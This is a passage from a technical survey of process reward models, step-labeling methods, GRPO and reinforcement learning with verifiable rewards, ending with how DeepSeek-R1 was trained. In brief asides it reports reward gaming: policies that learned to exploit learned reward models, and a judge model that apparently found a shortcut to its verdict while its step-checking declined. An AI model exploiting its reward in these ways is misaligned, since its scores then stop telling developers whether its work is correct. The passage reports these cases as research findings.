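DeepMind found that the two kinds of supervision lead to similar final answers largely by comparing imitation with answer-only training, a comparison Lightman and colleagues did not make. Both groups compared an ORM with a PRM for choosing among finished solutions, and both found the PRM better, so their disagreement is about how much step labels help. Using the PRM instead of the ORM lowered the share of wrong answers from 14.8% to 14.1% in DeepMind's test on GSM8K, and from 27.6% to 21.8% in Lightman and colleagues' test on MATH.

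Lightman and colleagues point to three differences from the earlier study: a more capable base model, far more human feedback and harder problems. Their small-scale experiment gives some evidence about the first two. Step labels helped even models with a small fraction of GPT-4's pretraining, and even with one labeled solution per problem. A reward model apparently does not have to be very large, or be trained on hundreds of thousands of labels, to benefit from step labels. However, the labels in this experiment came from a PRM that did need to be large and to be trained on that many labels.

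That makes the difficulty of the problems a likely cause. A GSM8K solution is short, so if the answer is wrong, the mistake can be in only a few steps. A long competition solution has many more steps where the mistake could be, so a label that identifies the wrong step adds more to the outcome label. Neither group varied the difficulty while keeping everything else the same, so this remains an inference.

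DeepMind's design also limited how far its PRM could outperform an ORM. DeepMind started the PRM as a copy of an ORM that already agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, then trained it on only 1,560 solutions at a low learning rate. The PRM chose among 96 solutions, whereas OpenAI's chose among as many as 1,860. OpenAI found that the PRM's advantage grows with the number of solutions to choose from.

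Uesato and colleagues had people read the steps of solutions with correct final answers, while Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Their results therefore don't show how often the solutions chosen by the process reward model (PRM) contained trace errors, meaning wrong steps behind a correct answer. Only Uesato and colleagues used step labels to train a policy, and in that training the PRM gave no clear advantage over the outcome reward model (ORM).

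### Later tests of the human labels

Final answers can be a misleading test of a PRM. A PRM should reject a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step, but best-of-N gives it no credit for doing so and may count the rejection against it. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on PRM800K and found that its best-of-N results did not reflect how well it judged steps. Choosing among eight solutions, it averaged 64.9% over seven tests, slightly below the 66.2% of a majority vote.

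ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The model trained on the human-labeled PRM800K dataset did better on this test than models trained on larger sets of automatically labeled data. On GSM8K problems, it located the first error in 53% of flawed solutions and accepted 95% of sound ones. On Omni-MATH, a much harder set, those figures fell to 30% and 86%. It recognized only 38% of flawed solutions that ended in the right answer.

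The limitation of best-of-N may not fully explain why Zhang and colleagues' PRM did worse than majority voting when OpenAI's had done much better. Their PRM was much smaller than OpenAI's and had only eight solutions to choose from. It was also trained on GPT-4's mistakes but tested on solutions from a Qwen model, which may make different mistakes.

The labels contain errors. OpenAI accepted annotators who agreed with its reference labels more than 75% of the time, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) infers that up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. That is a worst case, since most annotators presumably did better than the minimum.

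PRM800K's narrow range of problems may matter more. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), PRMs trained on 100,000 solutions, each to a different question, beat PRMs trained on 369,000 samples from PRM800K's 12,000 questions. The paper attributes this to the variety of questions, but a reasoning model labeled the new data, so the labels differed too.

Human labeling is too expensive to extend to many more problems. According to Zheng and colleagues, human labels now serve as a standard for checking cheaper labels, and often as the first examples used to produce them.

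## Step labels without human annotators

If a math problem has a known answer, a computer can label the steps of a solution. A model continues the solution from each step several times, and a program counts how often it reaches the known answer. Later methods take step scores from a model's token probabilities, from critiques that a model writes, or from activity inside the network. While a human annotator judges whether a step is correct, each automatic method measures something that usually goes along with correctness, so it mislabels a step when that measurement doesn't match whether the step is correct.

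### Completing the solution from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label step $t$, a model called the completer takes the solution up to and including that step and finishes it $N$ times. If $c$ of the completions reach the known answer, the step gets one of two labels:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (good)} & \text{if } c \geq 1 \\ 0 \text{ (bad)} & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

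Suppose that 6 of 8 completions succeed from the point just before a step, but only 1 of 8 once the step is in place. The soft label falls from 0.75 to 0.125, which suggests that the step did some damage. The hard label stays at "good" because one completion got through. That completion may have corrected the mistake, or made a second one that canceled it. (Progress rewards, a later idea in reinforcement learning, score a step by this kind of change.)

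With more completions, a bad step is more likely to get a hard label of "good" by luck. If the completer recovers from a certain bad step 5% of the time, the step is labeled good 19% of the time with four completions and 34% with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues found such an effect when they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four completions from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels were 86% accurate. With more completions, their accuracy fell, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. But PRMs trained on the two kinds of label did about equally well, and the team used hard labels because they were simpler to train on.

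Rollouts also mislabel good steps as bad on difficult problems. If the completer solves a problem only one time in ten even from a correct step, there is a 43% chance that all eight completions fail, which makes both labels 0. Rollouts would almost certainly miss the error in the face-mask trace, because its muddled second step already arrives at 12 and nearly every completion would end in the right answer.

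The labels were still good enough to train a useful PRM. Wang, Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer, with eight completions per step, to label about 440,000 solutions. They then had reward models choose among 256 solutions to each test problem. When LLaMA2-70B wrote the solutions, the PRM chose a correct one for 93.2% of GSM8K problems and the ORM for 91.8%. The gap was wider on MATH-500, where the PRM scored 44.5% and the ORM 40.4%. The same was true for the two other models they tried, which fits the idea that step labels help more when solutions are long. However, the reward models for the two tests had different base models, which could also have affected the gap.

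The PRM also picked correct solutions on MATH more often than a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times as large, and that PRM800K's labels cover mistakes made by GPT-4, while the solutions in their own dataset came from other models. The reward model's size also mattered. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose among solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, the results were worse than a majority vote.

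### Finding the first error by halving

With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution takes 80 completions to label. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that needs fewer completions because it uses binary search to find only the first error. Given a 16-step solution with a wrong answer, it first runs eight completions from the end of step 8. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first eight steps as correct and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. Four rounds narrow the error down to one step, using 32 completions instead of the 128 needed to label every step. Every round relies on the hard label, so one lucky completion in the first round can send the search into the wrong half.

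OmegaPRM also keeps the completions, since each is a new solution that may contain an error of its own. Together they form a tree of partial solutions, and the algorithm has to choose which branch to search next. Part of the choice depends on the score

$$Q = \alpha^{1-m}\, \beta^{\,\ell/L}$$

where $m$ is the share of completions that succeeded from the point where the branch starts and $\ell$ is the branch's length in tokens. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. A 500-token completion scores 0.83 if 7 of 8 succeeded from its starting point, and 0.49 if only 1 of 8 did. The aim is to find wrong answers that the model should have avoided, much as OpenAI gave its annotators convincing wrong solutions. A second term in the choice favors parts of the tree that the search has rarely visited.

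For the same amount of compute, this produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labeling every step separately. Luo and colleagues trained their PRM on a tenth of the 15 million. They report that it raised a version of Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on MATH-500, but most of that gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking a majority vote, which reached 67.2% without a PRM. Weighting the votes by OmegaPRM's scores added 2.2 points, while a PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 and one trained on the Math-Shepherd data added nothing.

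### Correct steps and promising steps

A rollout label estimates the chance that a particular completer will succeed from a given point. That chance can be low for a correct step, for example if the step starts a valid approach that the completer can't carry through, and high for a wrong step, like the one in the face-mask trace. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that training on rollout labels produces something closer to a value model, the network that predicts future reward in PPO, than to a model that checks whether each step is correct.

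*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the difference measurable with a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. The team gathered 3,400 solutions that 12 open models had written to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first error in each. The team kept a solution only if three experts out of at most five agreed. This rule discarded about 30% of solutions, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

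If a model locates the first error in a share $a$ of the flawed solutions and accepts a share $b$ of the sound ones, its score is the harmonic mean

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

which is low if either share is low. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 95% of the sound solutions to Omni-MATH problems but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones. Its $F_1$ there was 7.7 out of 100.

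Among solutions with the correct final answer, the expert labels also identified errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Rollout labels depend on final answers, which are weaker evidence that the steps are correct when the problems are harder.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on choosing among eight solutions, where a majority vote scored 66.2%:

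| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench $F_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels on the team's own data produced the PRM that was best at choosing among finished solutions (best-of-8) and worst at finding errors on ProcessBench. Human labels produced the reverse, with less than a third as much data. The best-of-8 differences are small, but they plausibly arise because a PRM that overlooks faulty steps is not penalized when only the final answer counts. Several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so in practice they had become outcome reward models.

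GSM8K was the only benchmark where the PRM trained on rollouts beat the one trained on human labels, by 74.0 to 68.2. On Omni-MATH it lost by 19.8 to 44.3 and accepted only 54% of the sound solutions. This pattern is expected if the completer nearly always solves an easy problem from a correct step but often fails on a hard one.

To clean up the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and a 72-billion-parameter general model used as a judge agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40% of the data, and training on it gave about the same ProcessBench performance as training on all the judge's labels. With a larger dataset filtered this way, their final 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in the best-of-8 test, the latter slightly above majority voting.

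Researchers disagree about whether soft or hard labels are better. Wang, Li and colleagues found no real difference. In a small test of step accuracy, Luo and colleagues found soft labels better, by 70.1% to 63.3%. Zhang and colleagues found little difference on unfiltered data but a clear advantage for hard labels after filtering. They argue that a correct step should count as fully correct, so a soft label of 0.6 trains the PRM to score it too low. When they varied the cutoff between good and bad steps, the best rule was to label a step bad only if all eight completions failed. Under that rule, the step that cut the success rate from 6 in 8 to 1 in 8 is still labelled good.

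Labels inferred from other signals are still weak at locating errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low $F_1$ on ProcessBench, and one of the PRMs released by Zhang and colleagues had the best overall result.

### Step scores from an outcome model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoided step labels altogether. They trained a language model $\pi_\theta$ as an ORM, but defined its score for a response in the same way as the implicit reward in DPO, by comparison with a reference model:

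$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training needs only a label for whether the final answer is right. The cross-entropy loss, the most data-efficient of those tested, raises $r(y)$ for correct responses and lowers it for incorrect ones. Unlike DPO, it doesn't need pairs of responses.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm splits into one term per step:

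$$r(y) = \sum_{t} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The term $r_t$ is the score of step $t$. Suppose a solution has three steps, to which the trained model assigns 2, 1.5 and 0.1 times the probability that the reference model does. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the step scores are 0.035, 0.020 and −0.115, which add up to a solution score of −0.060. Only the third step has a negative score, although nobody labeled it. The solution's score can also be divided among single tokens, so the same model can score every token.

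These scores have a close relation to rollouts. Add up the scores through step $t$ and call the sum $q_t$. Then

$$q_t = \beta \log \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\leq t})} \left[ e^{\,r(y)/\beta} \right]$$

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution. To see why, note that $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the probability ratio for the whole response. It equals the ratio for the part already written, which is $e^{q_t/\beta}$, times the ratio for the rest. Averaged over the reference model's continuations, the ratio for the rest is 1, because multiplying it by the reference probabilities leaves the trained model's probabilities, and those add up to 1. Only $e^{q_t/\beta}$ remains.

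So $q_t$ summarizes the scores of every possible completion without sampling any of them. For a fixed reward function, a very large $\beta$ makes this summary the ordinary average, like a soft label, and a $\beta$ near zero makes it the maximum, like a hard label. Yuan and colleagues argue that a value in between could avoid the errors of both. But the equation holds for any two language models, trained or not. Whether $q_t$ reflects a solution's prospects depends on how well the outcome training worked, and even then it estimates prospects, not correctness.

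In their experiments, labeling steps by rollouts took about 39 times as much compute as training an ORM. Their implicit PRM, trained on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, was better at choosing among solutions to MATH problems than their version of Math-Shepherd. Training it further on rollout labels did not improve it. PRIME later used the same kind of score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

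The implicit PRM is much weaker at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two released implicit PRMs, EurusPRM Stage 1 and Stage 2, on ProcessBench. Both scored about 31, close to the 28.9 of the PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data.

### PRMs that write a critique first

An ordinary PRM reads a solution and outputs a number after each step, without writing out any reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found that general models did better when they could write a critique before naming the first error. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2, higher than every PRM in the study, and OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Neither was trained as a PRM. Small models did poorly, however, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scoring 5.1.

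A generative PRM judges steps by generating text. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares generative PRMs that write only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step with ones that write a rationale before each verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduced ThinkPRM, which writes a long chain of thought about the solution. Trained on only 8,000 step labels, it beat ordinary PRMs trained on about 100 times as many by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. Its judgments also improved when it wrote for longer. *GenPRM* (2025) introduced a PRM of the same name that checks steps by writing and running code as well as by reasoning in words. Both methods use more compute per judgment because the PRM has to generate text for every solution it scores.

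ThinkPRM and GenPRM also depend on stronger models for training data, as Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters wrote the critiques, which the developers filtered against human step labels for ThinkPRM and rollout labels for GenPRM. In Fan and colleagues' comparison on ProcessBench, the 32-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 77.6. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored 59.1, not far above the 56.5 of the PRM trained on PRM800K.

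### TIPS: rewarding only the final verdict

Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, trains a judge without step labels or critiques from a stronger model. The judge reads a problem and a solution, writes a chain of thought, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if that verdict is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO uses this reward to make everything the judge wrote more or less likely, including the step labels, even though the reward never checks them. After training, the judge's step labels serve as the PRM's output.

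Checking the steps should help the judge reach the right verdict. In one example, a solution evaluates 0 raised to a very large power by citing the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. A 4-billion-parameter judge, before any TIPS training, wrote that the solution had applied the rule backwards and so concluded that the answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards critiques like this one because they tend to end in correct verdicts.

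Fan and colleagues compared several methods on the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For the best-of-8 test, majority voting scored 67.8%:

| Method | Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench $F_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted as a judge | None | 71.6 | 63.8 |
| PRM trained on denoised rollout labels | Rollouts | 69.2 | 61.7 |
| Implicit PRM | Outcomes of 197,000 solutions | 68.8 | 41.5 |
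| TIPS | Outcomes of 3,200 solutions | 72.8 | 77.7 |

Prompting the model to write a critique worked better than training it on rollout labels or as an implicit PRM. With the reasoning version of the same model, TIPS raised the ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. That beat GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, which scored about 79 as prompted judges, but was below o1-mini. Best-of-8 accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%, so better error-finding barely helped the model pick correct answers.

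Most of the gain depended on the written critique. When Fan and colleagues had the judge output its labels directly, one pass through the data raised the ProcessBench score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with a chain of thought.

They also give a theoretical argument. Let $D$ be the true verdict on the solution, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the judge's chain of thought, and $R$ the judge's internal representation before it starts writing. If the judge's verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

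$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information that the chain of thought carries about the step labels. The right side is the judge's initial uncertainty about the verdict, minus the uncertainty due to its remaining errors, minus any uncertainty that even perfect step labels would leave. If the verdict starts as a coin toss (1 bit), the judge errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and perfect step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the chain of thought must carry at least 0.43 bits about the step labels.

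A chain of thought could satisfy the bound by giving only the correct verdict, without locating the error, because knowing that a solution failed already provides some information about its steps. The case for TIPS therefore rests on the experiments, and the method failed in one of them. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined, apparently because the model had found a shortcut to the verdict. A version first trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved steadily on both measures.

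Gains were also smaller on AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first bad action in a record of an AI agent's work. Three models improved by 2.5 to 5.4 points, and the best reached 49.1%. An agent often fails because it leaves something out or gathers too little evidence, so there may be no single bad step to find.

### RoCo: confidence from inside the model

In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for step scores inside a mixture-of-experts model. Many layers of such a model contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that assigns each expert a probability for every token. Only the few experts with the highest probabilities process the token. Deng and colleagues added up those experts' probabilities, rescaled the sum within each layer and averaged over layers. A high value means the router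 strongly favored the experts it chose.

For each step $i$, their method, RoCo, computes

$$C_i = M_i + H_i - D_i$$

where $M_i$ is the average of this value over the step's tokens, $H_i$ is the average over the tokens at the beginning of the step, and $D_i$ is how much the value varies within the step. RoCo rescales each of the three to run from 0 to 1 within the solution. A step with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 scores 1.5, while one with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 scores −0.2. The model computes the routing probabilities anyway, so the scores need no rollouts, answers or judge.

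Because of the rescaling, $C_i$ ranks the steps of one solution against each other. Even a flawless solution has a lowest-scoring step, so the score can't show whether there is an error. RoCo keeps everything before the lowest-scoring step and has the model rewrite the rest. Deng and colleagues also trained an ordinary PRM to predict these scores, using a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model as the teacher, so that the method works on models without experts.

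Averaged over six tests, this PRM beat the better of two earlier automatic PRMs by 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on the model whose solutions it guided. All five models were small and old by 2026 standards. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 54.4% with no PRM and 58.9% with this one. Deng and colleagues checked whether routing reflects the quality of a step by comparing it with other PRMs' scores, not with human labels, so it may share those PRMs' mistakes. When they tried rewriting wrong solutions from every possible step, RoCo's choice was one of the best places to restart 58% of the time, compared with 51% for a random choice.

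### Searching with step scores

A PRM can also guide a solution while the model is writing it. In 2022, DeepMind used its PRM to pick each next step from several candidates, but the results were slightly worse than when it used the PRM to choose among finished solutions.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, studied how best to use a fixed amount of computation on a question, either through search guided by a process reward model (PRM) or with a model trained to revise its own answers. For both, the best way to use the computation depended on how hard the question was. Choosing the method by difficulty was more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra computation at test time let it beat a model 14 times as large that used the same total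 computation.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy depends on the model writing the solution and the PRM, as well as the problem's difficulty. With the strategy fitted to all three, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

However, searching step by step does not always beat ranking finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct propose eight versions of each step and used their best PRM, which has 72 billion parameters, to choose among them. This search averaged 66.6% over seven tests, while an ORM of the same size choosing among eight finished solutions averaged 66.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter PRM, the search averaged 63.5%, only a point above a majority vote.

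One reason is that this search never goes back, so a bad early choice spoils the later steps. Another is that a PRM trained to recognize correct steps may pick one that is correct but doesn't help reach the answer. As Zhang and colleagues note, search needs an estimate of the chance of reaching the answer from the current step, which is what rollouts measure. Rollout labels may therefore be better for training a PRM to guide search, even though they are poor for training one to find errors.

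Reasoning models now do much of this search within a single long trace. They try an approach, check it and backtrack, without a separate PRM to choose each step.

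## Reinforcement learning from checkable answers

Models learned to search within a single trace mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an answer checker supplies the reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models after pretraining. RLVR keeps the KL-penalized objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which returns a positive value if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The Tulu 3 team ran this stage after preference training and used PPO. *Tulu 3* acknowledges that others had already trained models this way on mathematics alone. The team added instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count, and made the method one stage in training a general-purpose model.

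*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks that DeepSeek used. For 26,000 math questions, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on hidden test cases. The science questions were multiple-choice, and the logic puzzles also had answers that a program could check. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. Unlike a learned reward model, these checks can't reward an answer for being long or sounding confident, but they still miss errors in the reasoning that led to it.

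### GRPO step by step

Most work on RLVR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to avoid PPO's value model, which is usually about as large as the policy and takes up a lot of memory. A value model is also hard to train here, because it must predict the reward at every token while the reward arrives only at the end. Long traces make the prediction harder, since the policy may later revise its early steps.

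GRPO compares each response with other responses to the same question:

1. Sample a group of $G$ responses to the question from the current policy.
2. Give each response $y_i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation. The result is the advantage, $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
4. Assign that advantage to every token of the response.
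5. Update the policy, then sample new responses.

The update maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{1}{G\,|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the response in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the clipping are the same as in PPO. The last term is the KL penalty, which GRPO estimates for each token as

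$$d_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

This is 0 if the policy and the reference model give the token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the policy's probability is twice the reference model's, the value is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or 0.19. In RLHF with PPO, the penalty is part of the reward and adds up over the tokens, which Guo and colleagues suspect can discourage long responses. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward, so the advantages depend only on the answers' scores.

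Suppose the policy answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. The right response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes every token of the right response more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. With three right answers and one wrong, the advantages would be +0.58 and −1.73, since the rarer result always has the larger advantage in absolute value.

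If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. The policy learns nothing from the group, and only the KL penalty still acts on it. For a question that the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At $p$ = 5% and $G$ = 8, about two-thirds of groups provide no training signal. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to 215,608 math problems with measured success rates and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would provide no signal.

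Shao and colleagues used a learned reward model to score the responses, so their experiment was not yet RLVR. With 64 responses per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also raised the score on CMATH, a set of Chinese school problems absent from this stage of training, from 84.6% to 88.8%.

The main benefit of GRPO over PPO is probably that it needs fewer computing resources. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on MATH, PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting for how much its advantage estimates rely on the value model's predictions. After they tuned that setting, PPO nearly matched GRPO.

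### One formula for five methods

Shao and colleagues also showed that several ways of training a model differ only in a few parts of a common gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} c(x,y,t)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The coefficient $c$ determines how strongly the update raises a token's probability, or lowers it if $c$ is negative. The data source $\mathcal{D}$ determines which responses the model trains on.

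| Method | Source of the responses | Source of the reward | Coefficient $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A fixed set chosen by people | None | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | The model before this training | Answer checker | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | Pairs from the model before this training | Preferences, or an answer checker in mathematics | Positive for the better response, negative for the other |
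| PPO | The current policy | Reward model | Advantage, using a value model |
| GRPO | The current policy | Reward model, or an answer checker in RLVR | Advantage within the group, plus a KL term |

The entries for PPO and GRPO assume one update per batch, so every ratio $\rho$ equals 1 and no clipping occurs. GRPO's KL term is $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$. With $\beta$ = 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, this term is −0.02 for a token whose probability has doubled relative to the reference model, which is small compared with an advantage of 1.73.

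Experiments can change one part of the formula at a time. Shao and colleagues changed rejection sampling to draw responses from the current policy instead of the original model. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this made little difference early in training, when the policy was still similar to the original model, but later the results were clearly better. GRPO, which also lowers the probability of wrong responses, did better still.

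### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 in September 2024. It reports that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. The model ranked in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and its AIME score would have placed it among the top 500 students in the United States.

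OpenAI did not publish the details of the method. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) explains that users received the answer but not the chain of thought, although they could see how many tokens it contained. Outsiders knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale, but could not reproduce it from OpenAI's description.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek released its R1 models four months later with a detailed account of the training. *Nature* published the account in 2025 after peer review. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that imitating human solutions would limit what the model could discover. People's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts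 that led to them.

DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers, but did not tell it how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using the markers. DeepSeek did not use a PRM or any other learned reward model for reasoning, because it had found that policies learned to exploit them.

Each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 in total, which comes to about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from where it began.

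R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking a majority vote over several responses raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, accuracy on the easier problems soon reached 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest level took longer to rise from about 55% to 90%.

The responses also grew longer throughout training, though the reward had no term for length. GRPO can produce this effect when longer traces reach the right answer more often than the others in their group. They then get positive advantages more often, and the policy shifts toward writing them. At step 8,200 the team doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped, so the old limit had apparently been too low.

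Guo and colleagues counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that the count rose to five to seven times its starting level during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. They use the phrase "aha moment" for one trace in which the model interrupts its own algebra to start again. The counts show that the style of the traces changed, but they don't measure how often a "wait" led to a useful correction. Longer traces would contain more of these words anyway.

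DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. The DeepSeek team says it included those answers unintentionally. The "Zero" in the name refers to the missing supervised stage, and how much of the reasoning ability was already in the base model is a separate question.

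Training R1-Zero took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Guo and colleagues assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the cost at about $202,000, not counting the base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute for this training at 3.75% of that used for pretraining.

### From R1-Zero to R1

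R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and its training covered little besides reasoning tasks. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages, and the table gives the scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge a model's answers to general requests.

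| Model or stage | Training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable traces | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
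| R1, stage 4 | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of task | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The traces for stage 1 came from R1-Zero. The team kept those with correct answers and a readable format, then had people and another DeepSeek model rewrite them in a conversational style. In stage 2, the team added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which discouraged the model from mixing languages but slightly lowered its performance.

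Stage 3 was large-scale rejection sampling. The model from stage 2 wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned the base model on the whole set, much as STaR restarts from the original model in each round. The team also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same examples. These models gained much of R1's reasoning ability without any reinforcement learning of their own.

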